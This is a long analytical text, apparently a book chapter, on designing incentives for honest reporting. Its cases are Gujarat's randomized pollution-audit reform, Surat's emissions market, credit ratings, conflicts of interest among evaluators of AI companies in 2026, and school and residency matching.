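With a 20% chance of a backcheck, the bribe must exceed 40,000 rupees. This is the Becker–Stigler condition from the Punjab example, with backchecks as the means of detection.

Two things reduce the bribe an auditor would need to below 40,000 rupees. First, an auditor who invents the readings saves the cost of taking them, which Duflo and colleagues put at about 26,000 rupees, so a bribe of a little over 14,000 would be enough. Second, an auditor can lose the licence only once. If an auditor lies for five plants, the chance that at least one gets a backcheck is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. The expected loss is about 134,000 rupees, or 27,000 per plant instead of 40,000. An auditor who already lies for several clients therefore has less to fear from adding another. Reducing pay for each inaccurate reading would avoid this problem.

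A plant will offer an auditor more for a false report if it expects a heavier penalty. A plant slightly over the limit won't pay 40,000 rupees to avoid a warning letter, but one that faces closure might pay much more. The board could backcheck more of the readings just below the limit, where false reports cluster, but auditors would probably learn to invent lower numbers.

The threat auditors faced in the first year of the experiment was also weaker than in the model. The researchers had announced no penalty for inaccuracy, and the board received only summary results, which it could not use to punish individual auditors. Auditors may have feared losing their licences anyway, or they may have seen less reason to lie once plants could no longer choose them.

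### Which change mattered

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system received all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change alone, and they argue that each would have been weak without the others. An auditor with a higher fee and no backchecks could pocket the extra money and continue inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, even with some risk of a backcheck. And an auditor assigned at random but paid 24,000 rupees could not afford to do the work.

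The higher fee was probably not decisive by itself. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more than under the old system, but taking the measurements cost them 26,000 more, so many earned less from honest work than they had from inventing the numbers.

Some evidence suggests that accuracy pay helped. Under the new system, the pollution auditors reported fell in the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. The earlier fall could mean that plants were getting cleaner, but it could also mean that auditors were learning that nobody punished inaccurate reports. The researchers introduced accuracy pay for everyone at once, so something else that changed between the two years might explain the rise.

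The results also cover only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the backchecks might eventually collude with the auditors. This is Hurwicz's problem of who guards the guardians, though the colleges that did the backchecks did not depend on the plants or the auditors for pay.

### Honest reports and the regulator's response

About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the difference. When the researchers limited the influence of the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

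Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this, because an honest report was much riskier for a very dirty plant than for one slightly over the limit. When the board's own inspectors found a plant at up to 1.5 times the limit, it issued a closure notice or cut off the plant's utilities less than 10% of the time. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so over 70% of the time.

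The reform might therefore have achieved little under a regulator that ignored violations. Gujarat's board was fairly strict and had disconnected about a tenth of the plants in the experiment at least once in the year before it began. Plants could also avoid the audit. About 30% submitted no report in a given year, and there are signs that the dirtiest plants under the old system were among them.

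### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved the new system in 2012, but they needed the High Court's consent, which took until 2015. Since March 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software has assigned auditors at random, so neither the plants nor the board's officials can choose them. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price.

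3ie announced in 2015 that the new rules would also require someone to double-check auditors' work. In its brief four years later, 3ie reported that the board had still not introduced on-site backchecks. Officials instead read the audit reports, which may catch a careless forgery but not a plausible invented number. A former official said that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. 3ie suggests that the reason may have been a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

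In the model's terms, Gujarat removed $F$ but left $p$ close to zero. Auditors no longer need to please plants to get work, but even a small bribe can make lying worthwhile. The experiment never tested random assignment without backchecks, so it is uncertain how well this version works.

The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar systems but did not adopt them, partly because they had no existing auditors to reassign. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment and bar auditors with a financial interest in the plant. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines. Under the rules, an auditor's duties also include audits assigned by a project's owner, which seems to conflict with random assignment. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system will also need pooled fees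 and repeat audits by regulators.

### A market for emissions in Surat

Another way to deal with dishonest auditors is to rely on them less. In *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) tested a market for particulate emissions in Surat, where devices in plants' chimneys measured pollution continuously. Three of the four researchers who ran the audit experiment also worked on this study.

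An earlier randomized trial found that merely installing the devices had no effect on emissions. The law allowed the board to penalise plants only on the basis of samples taken in person, so the better information from the devices did not make a penalty more likely.

The market gave the readings legal force. All 318 plants in the trial had to install the devices, and the researchers randomly assigned 162 of them to the market and 156 to stay under the old rules. The board capped the market plants' total emissions, lowering the cap in steps from 280 to 170 tonnes a month. Each permit allowed a plant to emit one kilogram. The board gave out 80% of the permits free and auctioned the rest, and plants could trade them every week.

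A plant that emitted more than its permits allowed paid a fine of 200 rupees per extra kilogram, while permits cost between 5 and 16 rupees. The board took the fine from a deposit the plant had paid in advance, much like the bond Becker and Stigler proposed for officials. To discourage plants from switching off their devices, the rules required gaps in the data to be filled with high estimates.

Trading also addressed the board's lack of information about which plants can cut pollution cheaply. Each plant has a fair idea of its own costs and can profit by acting on it. Greenstone and colleagues illustrate this with two plants that would each emit 1,090 kilograms under a uniform limit. At a permit price of 11.25 rupees, the plant with lower costs cuts its emissions to 366 kilograms and sells its spare permits. The other buys permits and emits 1,814 kilograms. Total emissions stay the same,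 but the first plant gains about 2,500 rupees and the second about 1,300.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Plants holding enough permits | 99% of the time, compared with 66% meeting the old standard before the trial |
| Particulate emissions | 20 to 30% lower than at plants under the old rules |
| Running costs of pollution control | An estimated 11% lower for the same total emissions |

The lower costs came from trading, and the lower emissions came from a strict cap and predictable fines. In the first period, for example, the board closed a plant that had not paid its deposit and let it reopen only after it paid a penalty of more than ten times the cost of the permits it lacked.

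The researchers estimate that the benefits of a citywide market would be at least 25 times its costs if it cut industrial emissions by 30%. The estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how pollution shortens lives and what a year of life is worth. The researchers also helped design the market and sat on the committee that oversaw it, so an independent evaluation would be valuable. Someone must still calibrate the devices honestly, and an occasional backcheck could test whether they do.

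The board added the control plants to the market in 2022 and opened a second market in Ahmedabad in 2023. Mongabay India's *Trading emissions to help cut air pollution more effectively* (2025) cautions that other states may struggle to copy the system because their pollution boards lack capacity, which Gujarat's board took years to build.

### Credit ratings, where the issuer still pays

In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no other reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites a trial of environmental audits to argue that AI companies should not choose or pay their auditors. Credit rating agencies are an older example of the same conflict of interest. A company that issues bonds usually chooses and pays the agency that rates them, and a better rating lets it borrow more cheaply.

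Duflo and colleagues point to two studies from 2011 that suggest business interests affect credit ratings. John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied one agency's ratings of securities backed by bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

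Reforms after the 2008 financial crisis still let issuers choose their rating agency. An agreement with New York's attorney general made agencies charge upfront, which makes it harder for an issuer to withhold payment over a bad rating. But the issuer can take its next bond elsewhere, so the agency still risks losing $F$. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to some new securities, but the final Dodd–Frank Act only required regulators to study the idea, and they did not adopt it.

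Politics probably explains part of this. In Gujarat, the plants, the auditors and the board all disliked the old system, and a court had already made audits compulsory. Issuers and rating agencies had much more to lose from random assignment, while the cost of inflated ratings was spread across many investors. Having investors pay is also difficult, because a rating one investor buys soon reaches others who have not paid.

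Ratings also pose a technical obstacle because they can't be checked quickly. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading within days, but a rating is a forecast. A company with a good rating may default through bad luck, and it may take years to learn whether an agency's ratings were accurate on average. Without a quick backcheck, an agency with guaranteed work and a fixed fee would have less reason to inflate its ratings, but also less reason to study issuers carefully.

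## Evaluators of AI companies: the auditor's conflict of interest in 2026

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models usually choose their own outside evaluators, much as factories in Gujarat once chose their auditors. The AI companies also decide how much the evaluators can see. In late 2026 most outside evaluation in the United States was still voluntary, but companies, evaluators and legislators were writing rules for it.

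### What evaluators do and who lets them in

An outside evaluator tests a model, or checks its developer's claims about it, and reports the result. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI companies, developers' own staff usually assess a new model in two stages. They first test what the model can do in areas that matter for safety, then test whether their safeguards work. Outsiders can confirm or add to either stage. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for wider audits that also cover how a company protects its models from theft, uses them internally and makes decisions about safety.

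AI companies usually invite or hire the evaluators who test their models. In both cases, the company largely controls what the evaluator tests and what the public learns (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Companies have also limited evaluators' access to details of their models and given them very little time.

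Charitable donors pay for some of this work, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls their support unpredictable and insufficient. Donations can replace a company's fee, but an evaluator still needs the company's permission to study an unreleased model.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" outside evaluators by giving them access like an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements gave them less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

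The evaluators also have indirect ties to the companies. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced the money and careers behind the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support many of the evaluators. Staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. The head of Guidelight, for example, worked at OpenAI and then at a charitable foundation. Bak-Coleman criticises this structure but does not show that any donor or former employer changed a finding.

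### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. According to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company must do four things:

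- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an "independent external auditor or evaluator" check them as well
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and oversee the response.

In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company can therefore choose its auditor before settling the standards for the controls the auditor will examine. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

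The accord also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably gain from strict qualifications, but the criticism is sound. A company could even hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them.

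### State laws and federal bills

State legislators have gone further than the accord in some respects. They often call the evaluators "independent verification organisations". Kalkar and colleagues describe four laws passed in 2026:

| State | What the law does |
|---|---|
| Illinois | Requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risks from 2028 |
| California | Lets evaluators earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but does not require anyone to use them |
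| Connecticut | Sets up a pilot in which the state can select up to five evaluators |
| Virginia | Has a state commission study whether such organisations would be useful |

If audits are compulsory, a company can't respond to a critical evaluator by dropping evaluation altogether. But if it can still switch to a more lenient evaluator, it has the same power as a bond issuer choosing a rating agency.

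Members of Congress have proposed national rules, none of which had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that the publication Transformer described in December, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies.

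### The evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum published a standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, in December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance* page, so evaluators wrote the rules for their own work. The standard covers access to models, payment that depends on results, and when staff should withdraw from an evaluation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the standard's rules on conflicts of interest and found gaps in each.

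| Subject | AEF-1's rule | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The company under evaluation must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances | Control by one of that company's competitors |
| Ownership | The evaluator must disclose a competitor's stake in it | The competitor can keep the stake |
| Employment | The evaluator must state whether staff on the project also work for the company or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |
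| Other conflicts | The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | Conflicts the checklist does not ask about, such as shares an evaluator has given to a sister |

The question about employment covers only simultaneous employment, and this gap has already mattered. One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, yet METR could correctly answer "No". Another evaluator joined METR from OpenAI and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

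An assessor's investors may also include a competitor of the company it assesses. Anthropic invested in 2025 in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four new assessors, though nothing suggests that Anthropic controls it. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not bar Goodfire from the work. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines: a member with ties to a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on recommendations relevant to those ties.

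Bak-Coleman's other two objections are that donors to evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that an evaluator may soften a report in the hope that the company will invite it back. A checklist cannot easily remove these pressures.

People involved in the forum responded to his first article by pointing him to AEF-1. Its defenders can also point to METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which is broader than the checklist. It requires staff to list their potential conflicts and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them in full would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks was METR's own list of disclosures, so METR had disclosed the conflict publicly even though the checklist had no question about it. He expects others to reply that donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs.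 That would remove some of the financial interest but not old friendships or hopes of future work.

The forum addressed some of these pressures in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed. It has five conditions:

- AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings.
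- Each company should use several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board and publish their findings, with redactions only for reasons such as security and privacy.
- Companies should not retaliate over unwelcome findings, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such a dispute.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work.

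The fourth condition takes account of the pressure that comes from future work, but a company can still drop an evaluator without giving a reason, and the letter gives nobody the power to overrule that decision. The objection about employment is much easier to meet. A question about employment in the past four years and current job talks would be little burden to evaluators, and the forum has no obvious reason not to add it. The objection about donors is harder, because few besides AI investors and AI companies have both the money and the interest to pay for this work.

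### Choosing the best of many scores

A company can also get a misleading result from an evaluator that measures honestly. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows people answers from two anonymous models and ranks the models by which answers people prefer. Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues documented this in 2025, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026).

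Testing many variants raises the best score even if none of them is better than the others. Suppose every variant has a true score of 1,300, and luck moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single variant will average 1,300, the best of 10 about 1,315, and the best of 27 about 1,320. In Singh and colleagues' simulations, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points. The leaderboard's operator could remove the effect of luck by rescoring the chosen variant with new votes, or expose it by publishing every result.

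Dave and colleagues built a simulation of what happens when an evaluator sells AI companies ways to improve their scores. Six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, several kinds of investors and other funders, and 51 groups of users interact over 40 monthly rounds. In the version with a captured evaluator, companies pay a fee for each model they submit and keep only their best score. Paying companies also learn early which skills a new test will reward.

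The researchers' results for this version were weak and mixed. In 30 runs where companies followed simple programmed rules, the market became more concentrated on average, but the difference could easily be chance. In two runs where language models (AI systems trained on text that can follow instructions) made the companies' decisions, the market became less concentrated. The gap between a model's published score and how well it served users also widened slightly in both of those runs.

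Two runs are too few to establish an effect, and a wider gap is expected when companies can discard their worst scores. The simulated evaluator also never alters a score to please a customer, so the study tests what happens when an evaluator sells extra attempts and early information, a different problem from the false reports in Gujarat.

Keeping the test questions secret is a common defence against gaming. In the main experiment with the same simulation, secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on 10 of 13 tests. It widened the gap on the other three, where the secret version gave more credit for skills that companies had already concentrated on. Secrecy also fails if a company helps pay for a test and learns what is in it before its competitors do. Dave and colleagues cite OpenAI's involvement with the mathematics test FrontierMath as a real example of such sponsorship.

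### Four ways to appoint an evaluator

The proposals for reform differ mainly in who has power over the evaluator. The table shows each design in its simplest form.

| Design | Who pays | Who can dismiss the evaluator | Who checks the evaluator's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A committee assigns evaluators | An independent fund | The committee | The committee, for example by ordering a repeat test |
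| Companies hire evaluators under disclosure rules | The company under evaluation | The same company | Whoever reads the disclosures |
| Government evaluators | Taxpayers | Senior officials | Congress and the courts, if they can see the results |
| An industry body sets standards and approves evaluators | The company under evaluation | The company, or the body by withdrawing its approval | The industry body |

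Assignment by a committee is closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an organisation that would accredit and fund evaluators. Under the plan in Tech Policy Press, AI companies would pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would bring in its founding members to make the first payments.

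Pooling the companies' payments helps because no single company pays a particular evaluator. But if contributions are voluntary, companies can still punish evaluators as a group by giving less, and if the companies' own association runs the fund, it may prefer evaluators who cause little trouble. A compulsory levy, run by a committee without company members, would avoid both problems. The committee would also need the power to make companies open their models to the evaluators it assigned, because guaranteed funding doesn't ensure access.

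Disclosure rules are the easiest to adopt and the weakest. They tell readers about a conflict but leave it in place, and most readers cannot tell how much it affected the report. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. A favourable report on a narrow question would do this if customers or courts took it as approval of the whole model. Brundage and colleagues would add standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation.

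Government evaluators do not need the companies' money, but they answer to politicians. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre had agreements to examine models from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the centre, which is supposed to be independent, were asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration may not welcome a bad result if it wants the industry to grow, or may be too eager for one if it is quarrelling with the company.

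Secrecy makes such pressure harder to detect. In August the White House announced it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but would not reveal its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Evaluators who worked inside companies would also get to know the staff and might hope to be hired there, which could lead to the kind of capture critics saw at the FAA.

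An industry body can write technical standards faster than a legislature, and its members understand the work. Its weakness is that the members also bear the burden of any strict rules they adopt. This applies to evaluators as well as AI companies, since a rule against staff evaluating a recent employer would force member evaluators to replace some of their staff on some projects.

### Why a model is harder to audit than a chimney

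Evaluators have very few possible clients, which makes each one powerful. An auditor in Gujarat had reason to be honest only if $qV \ge F$, where $q$ was the chance that a lie would cost the auditor all future work, $V$ the value of that work and $F$ the value of one client's business. For an evaluator with $n$ equally valuable clients, $F$ is $V/n$, so the condition becomes

$$q \ge \frac{1}{n}.$$

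A team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year, so with a full list of clients it would need to face about a 7% chance of exposure. An evaluator with four AI companies as clients would need to face a 25% chance. For an evaluator funded by donations, $V$ is the value of the research that access makes possible, and the result is the same. The calculation leaves out conscience, which probably has a strong influence on people who chose this work because they worry about AI. It also leaves out the embarrassment to a company that drops an evaluator right after a critical report. But an evaluator can please a client without lying, by agreeing to test less or by wording a finding gently, with almost no chance of exposure.

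Experts are scarce, and many learned their skills at the companies they would evaluate. A long waiting period before they could work as evaluators would remove the conflict but also exclude much of the expertise. Disclosing recent jobs and keeping evaluators off reports about their former employers would preserve more of it, although a small organisation might then have nobody for some projects.

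Evaluators also lack an agreed measurement that someone else can repeat, such as engineers have when they sample a chimney's emissions. Two honest evaluators can reach different conclusions about whether a model is dangerous because they wrote different tests or one worked harder to draw out its abilities. Suppose honest evaluators disagree about 20% of findings, and a second evaluator would dispute 80% of softened findings. If evaluators soften 10 findings in every 100, a backcheck of all 100 will produce 8 disagreements over softened findings and 18 over honest ones. A penalty for every disagreement would therefore punish more than twice as many honest findings as softened ones.

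Backchecks would be more useful if evaluators answered narrower questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims a developer has made, and publish the results. A second evaluator can repeat the test of a specific claim more easily than they can check an overall impression. However, the developer would choose which claims to make.

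AI models also change faster than the plants in Gujarat, which were still much the same when an engineer arrived for the backcheck. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A company could keep an unchanged copy for the second evaluator, but the evaluator would have to trust that it was the same model that customers use. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not currently feasible.

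Nobody has yet tested any of the four designs in an experiment. Six companies are too few to divide into groups as Duflo and colleagues divided 473 plants, but researchers could randomise the evaluations instead. They could take 60 safety claims and split them in half at random. The companies would choose and pay the evaluators for one half, and a committee would assign and pay evaluators for the other. A second evaluator would then repeat all 60 evaluations. If the company-chosen evaluators were more favourable than the repeat evaluations and the assigned ones were not, that would be good evidence for assignment. The experiment would probably understate the benefit, because an evaluator assigned to one claim might still want the company to hire it for the next.

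## School and hospital matching: rules that make honesty the best strategy

A school district cannot verify which schools families prefer, so it has to ask them, and it can trust their answers only if its rules do not penalize honesty. Boston's rules penalized honesty until 2005, when the city adopted a procedure under which no family can gain by misstating its preferences. American hospitals hire new doctors through a similar procedure. Many applicants still misstate their preferences, even when doing so can only hurt them.

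### Honest families under Boston's old rules

Each spring, families in Boston listed up to five schools in order of preference. Each school gave priority to certain pupils, such as those with a sibling there or living within walking distance, and a lottery broke ties. The district first considered only first choices and filled each school in order of priority. It then gave any remaining seats to pupils who had listed the school second, and so on. Every assignment was final, so a pupil who missed their first choice might find their second already full.

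Suppose three schools have one seat each, and three pupils rank them as follows.

| Pupil | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lake | Hill | Park |
| Ben | Hill | Lake | Park |
| Cal | Hill | Lake | Park |

Ana has the highest priority at Hill, followed by Cal and then Ben. At Lake the order is Ben, Ana, Cal. Park will take anyone.

If all three families are honest, Ana gets Lake because nobody else listed it first, and Cal gets Hill ahead of Ben. Ben has the highest priority at Lake, his second choice, but Ana already has the seat, so he goes to Park, his last choice.

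Ben's parents could have prevented this by listing Lake first. Ben would then have taken Lake ahead of Ana. Ana would have tried Hill next, where she has the highest priority, but Cal would already have had the seat. If Ana's parents had anticipated this and listed Hill first, Cal would have ended up at Park.

| Who misstates their preferences | Ana gets | Ben gets | Cal gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Lake (1st choice) | Park (3rd) | Hill (1st) |
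| Ben | Park (3rd) | Lake (2nd) | Hill (1st) |
| Ana and Ben | Hill (2nd) | Lake (2nd) | Park (3rd) |

*School choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, 2003) found serious flaws in how Boston and several other American cities assigned pupils to schools. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) later showed that when only some families strategise, honest pupils in effect lose their priority to strategic ones at every school except their first choice.

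Many Boston parents understood this. One parents' group advised its members either to rank first a school they liked that had spare seats, or to rank a popular school first and a safer one second. The district's own guide told parents who wanted a better chance of their "first choice" to "consider choosing less popular schools".

Listing a popular school second was always a mistake, because a school with more first-choice applicants than seats was full before the second round. In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) looked for this mistake in the lists of 15,135 pupils and found that 2,910 of them, or 19%, had put two such schools at the top. Of these, 782 received no assignment, and 63 of them would have got a school on their list by leaving out the second one. This small number covers only one kind of mistake, which the researchers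 could detect without knowing what families really wanted, and it leaves out pupils like Ben.

The reform began with a Boston Globe story in 2003. The district then asked the researchers for evidence and advice, and the School Committee voted for the change in July 2005. Its staff argued mainly that the new rules would be fairer because they would protect parents who did not strategise or did it badly. The leader of the parents' group opposed the change, which makes sense if its members were gaining from other families' honesty.

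However, the old rules did not hurt every honest family. Cal does better under them unless both of the others strategise. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm proved in *Playing on a Level Field* (2020) that when many pupils share the same priority, as they did in Boston, many honest pupils may prefer the old system and many others the new one. The argument that the reform makes choosing schools simpler is therefore stronger than the argument that it gets honest families better schools. Versions of the old rules survive elsewhere, and *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (2024) lists Barcelona and Beijing as examples.

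### Deferred acceptance

Boston replaced its old rules with deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each pupil applies to their favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest. Rejected pupils apply to their next choice, and that school compares them with the pupils it is already holding by priority alone, so a later applicant can displace an earlier one. The places become final when the rejections stop. In practice, families submit a ranked list once and a computer carries out the steps.

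With honest lists, the example runs like this:

1. Ana applies to Lake, and Ben and Cal apply to Hill. Lake keeps Ana. Hill keeps Cal and rejects Ben.
2. Ben applies to Lake, which keeps him and rejects Ana.
3. Ana applies to Hill, which keeps her and rejects Cal.
4. Cal applies to Lake, which rejects him because Ben has higher priority.
5. Cal applies to Park and gets the seat.

Ben gets Lake even though he listed it second. The result is also stable, meaning that no pupil prefers another school that has an empty seat or has admitted someone with lower priority.

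Honesty is a dominant strategy for pupils because being turned away by one school does not weaken their claim on the next. This holds even when an ambitious application sets off a chain of rejections that comes back to the applicant. Suppose Eve provisionally holds a place at school X and Finn holds one at school Y. Dan applies to X and displaces Eve. Eve moves to Y and displaces Finn, who moves to X and displaces Dan. Dan then applies to Y, his second choice, but Eve is there and has higher priority. He would also have lost Y if he had applied there first, because he would have displaced Finn, Finn would have displaced Eve from X, and Eve would have displaced Dan from Y. Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved in 1981, and Alvin Roth in 1982, that an applicant can never gain by submitting a false list.

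Each pupil can be thought of as choosing from a menu of schools. The other families' lists and the schools' priorities determine what is on the menu, and the pupil's own list cannot change it. The procedure gives each pupil the school on their menu that they ranked highest. Ben's menu contains Lake and Park, and Ana's contains Hill and Park, so neither can do better than by submitting an honest list. Honest bidding is safe in Vickrey's auction for a similar reason, since the other bids set the price.

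Stability can rule out swaps that would help some pupils and hurt none. Ana would rather be at Lake and Ben at Hill, so both would gain by swapping, and Cal would still be at Park. The procedure doesn't allow the swap because Cal has higher priority at Hill than Ben does. No other stable assignment would be better for any of the pupils, so they can gain only if the district overrides someone's priority.

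The economists also offered Boston a procedure called top trading cycles, which makes such swaps. Ana, who has top priority at Hill, and Ben, who has top priority at Lake, would trade priorities. This procedure is also strategy-proof, but Ben would get a seat at Hill even though Cal had higher priority there. Boston's officials were uneasy about letting families trade priorities that the district had granted for a particular school, such as the priority for siblings.

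### Hospitals and new doctors

American hospitals were using a similar procedure before theorists described it. In the 1940s they competed for medical students by making offers earlier and earlier, sometimes two years before graduation. They set up a central clearinghouse in the early 1950s, and Roth later showed that it produced the same matches as deferred acceptance with hospitals applying to students. In the 1990s Roth and Elliott Peranson redesigned it so that students apply to hospitals. In 2023 the match offered 37,425 first-year positions, according to *Natural interviewing equilibria in matching settings*.

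Stability matters more in matching doctors to hospitals than in Boston's school assignment, because a hospital and a doctor who prefer each other to their assigned partners can make a private deal. Some regions of the British National Health Service tried rules like Boston's old ones for matching doctors and eventually abandoned those rules.

Hospitals also have preferences, which they can misstate. Suppose Dr Ito wants to work at City and Dr Jones at County, but City prefers Jones and County prefers Ito. If everyone is honest, both doctors get their first choice and both hospitals get their second. But City can claim that Ito is unacceptable. Ito then applies to County, which drops Jones, and Jones applies to City, so City gets its first choice by lying.

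Roth proved that no stable procedure makes honesty a dominant strategy for both sides. When each hospital hires several doctors, no stable procedure does so even for the hospitals alone. Boston avoided the problem because the district, rather than the schools, set the priorities. The problem exists in the residency match but seems small. Roth and Peranson, in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, found surprisingly few opportunities for manipulation, because each applicant interviews at only a small fraction of the hospitals.

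Some researchers would give up stability to satisfy more people. *Improving Residency Matching Through Computational Optimization* proposes choosing the match that minimises the sum of everyone's ranks, counting a first choice as 1, a second as 2 and so on. On past lists, this placed more applicants and gave more of them their first choice. But applicants wrote those lists under rules that made honesty safe. Under the new rule, an applicant could move a realistic second choice down to tenth place, so that sending them there would add 10 to the total instead of 2. The optimiser would then be more likely to give them their first choice. Once applicants learned to do this, their lists would no longer show what they wanted, and the gains might disappear.

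### People who misreport anyway

*An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match* (Rees-Jones and Skowronek, 2018) reports an experiment with 1,714 medical students from 25 American schools, run shortly after the deadline for their real residency lists. The students ranked five invented programmes, each worth a gift card of between $7.50 and $50, and the standard algorithm matched them. The best strategy was to rank the programmes from most to least valuable, but 23% of the students did not. Most of these students listed all five in the wrong order, and the others left some out.

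The students may have been more careful with their real lists, because their careers were at stake rather than a gift card. But 33% of those who said they had misreported in the real match also misreported in the experiment, compared with 23% of the others. Rees-Jones's earlier survey, reported in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, found that 17% of medical students described their real list as not truthful. Only 5% gave strategic reasons. Some of the rest mentioned their families or where they wanted to live, which are good reasons to prefer one hospital to another.

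Misreporting in real lists is hard to detect because researchers seldom know what applicants want. They can detect some of it in Israel's match for graduate degrees in psychology, where some programmes have both funded and unfunded places and applicants rank the two separately. The funding is prestigious and comes with no conditions, so almost nobody should prefer the unfunded place. In *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place in such a programme. In 137 of them (19.5%), the applicant had ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out.

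Every email from the matching system told these applicants to rank honestly, and a message popped up if they listed only some of a programme's places.

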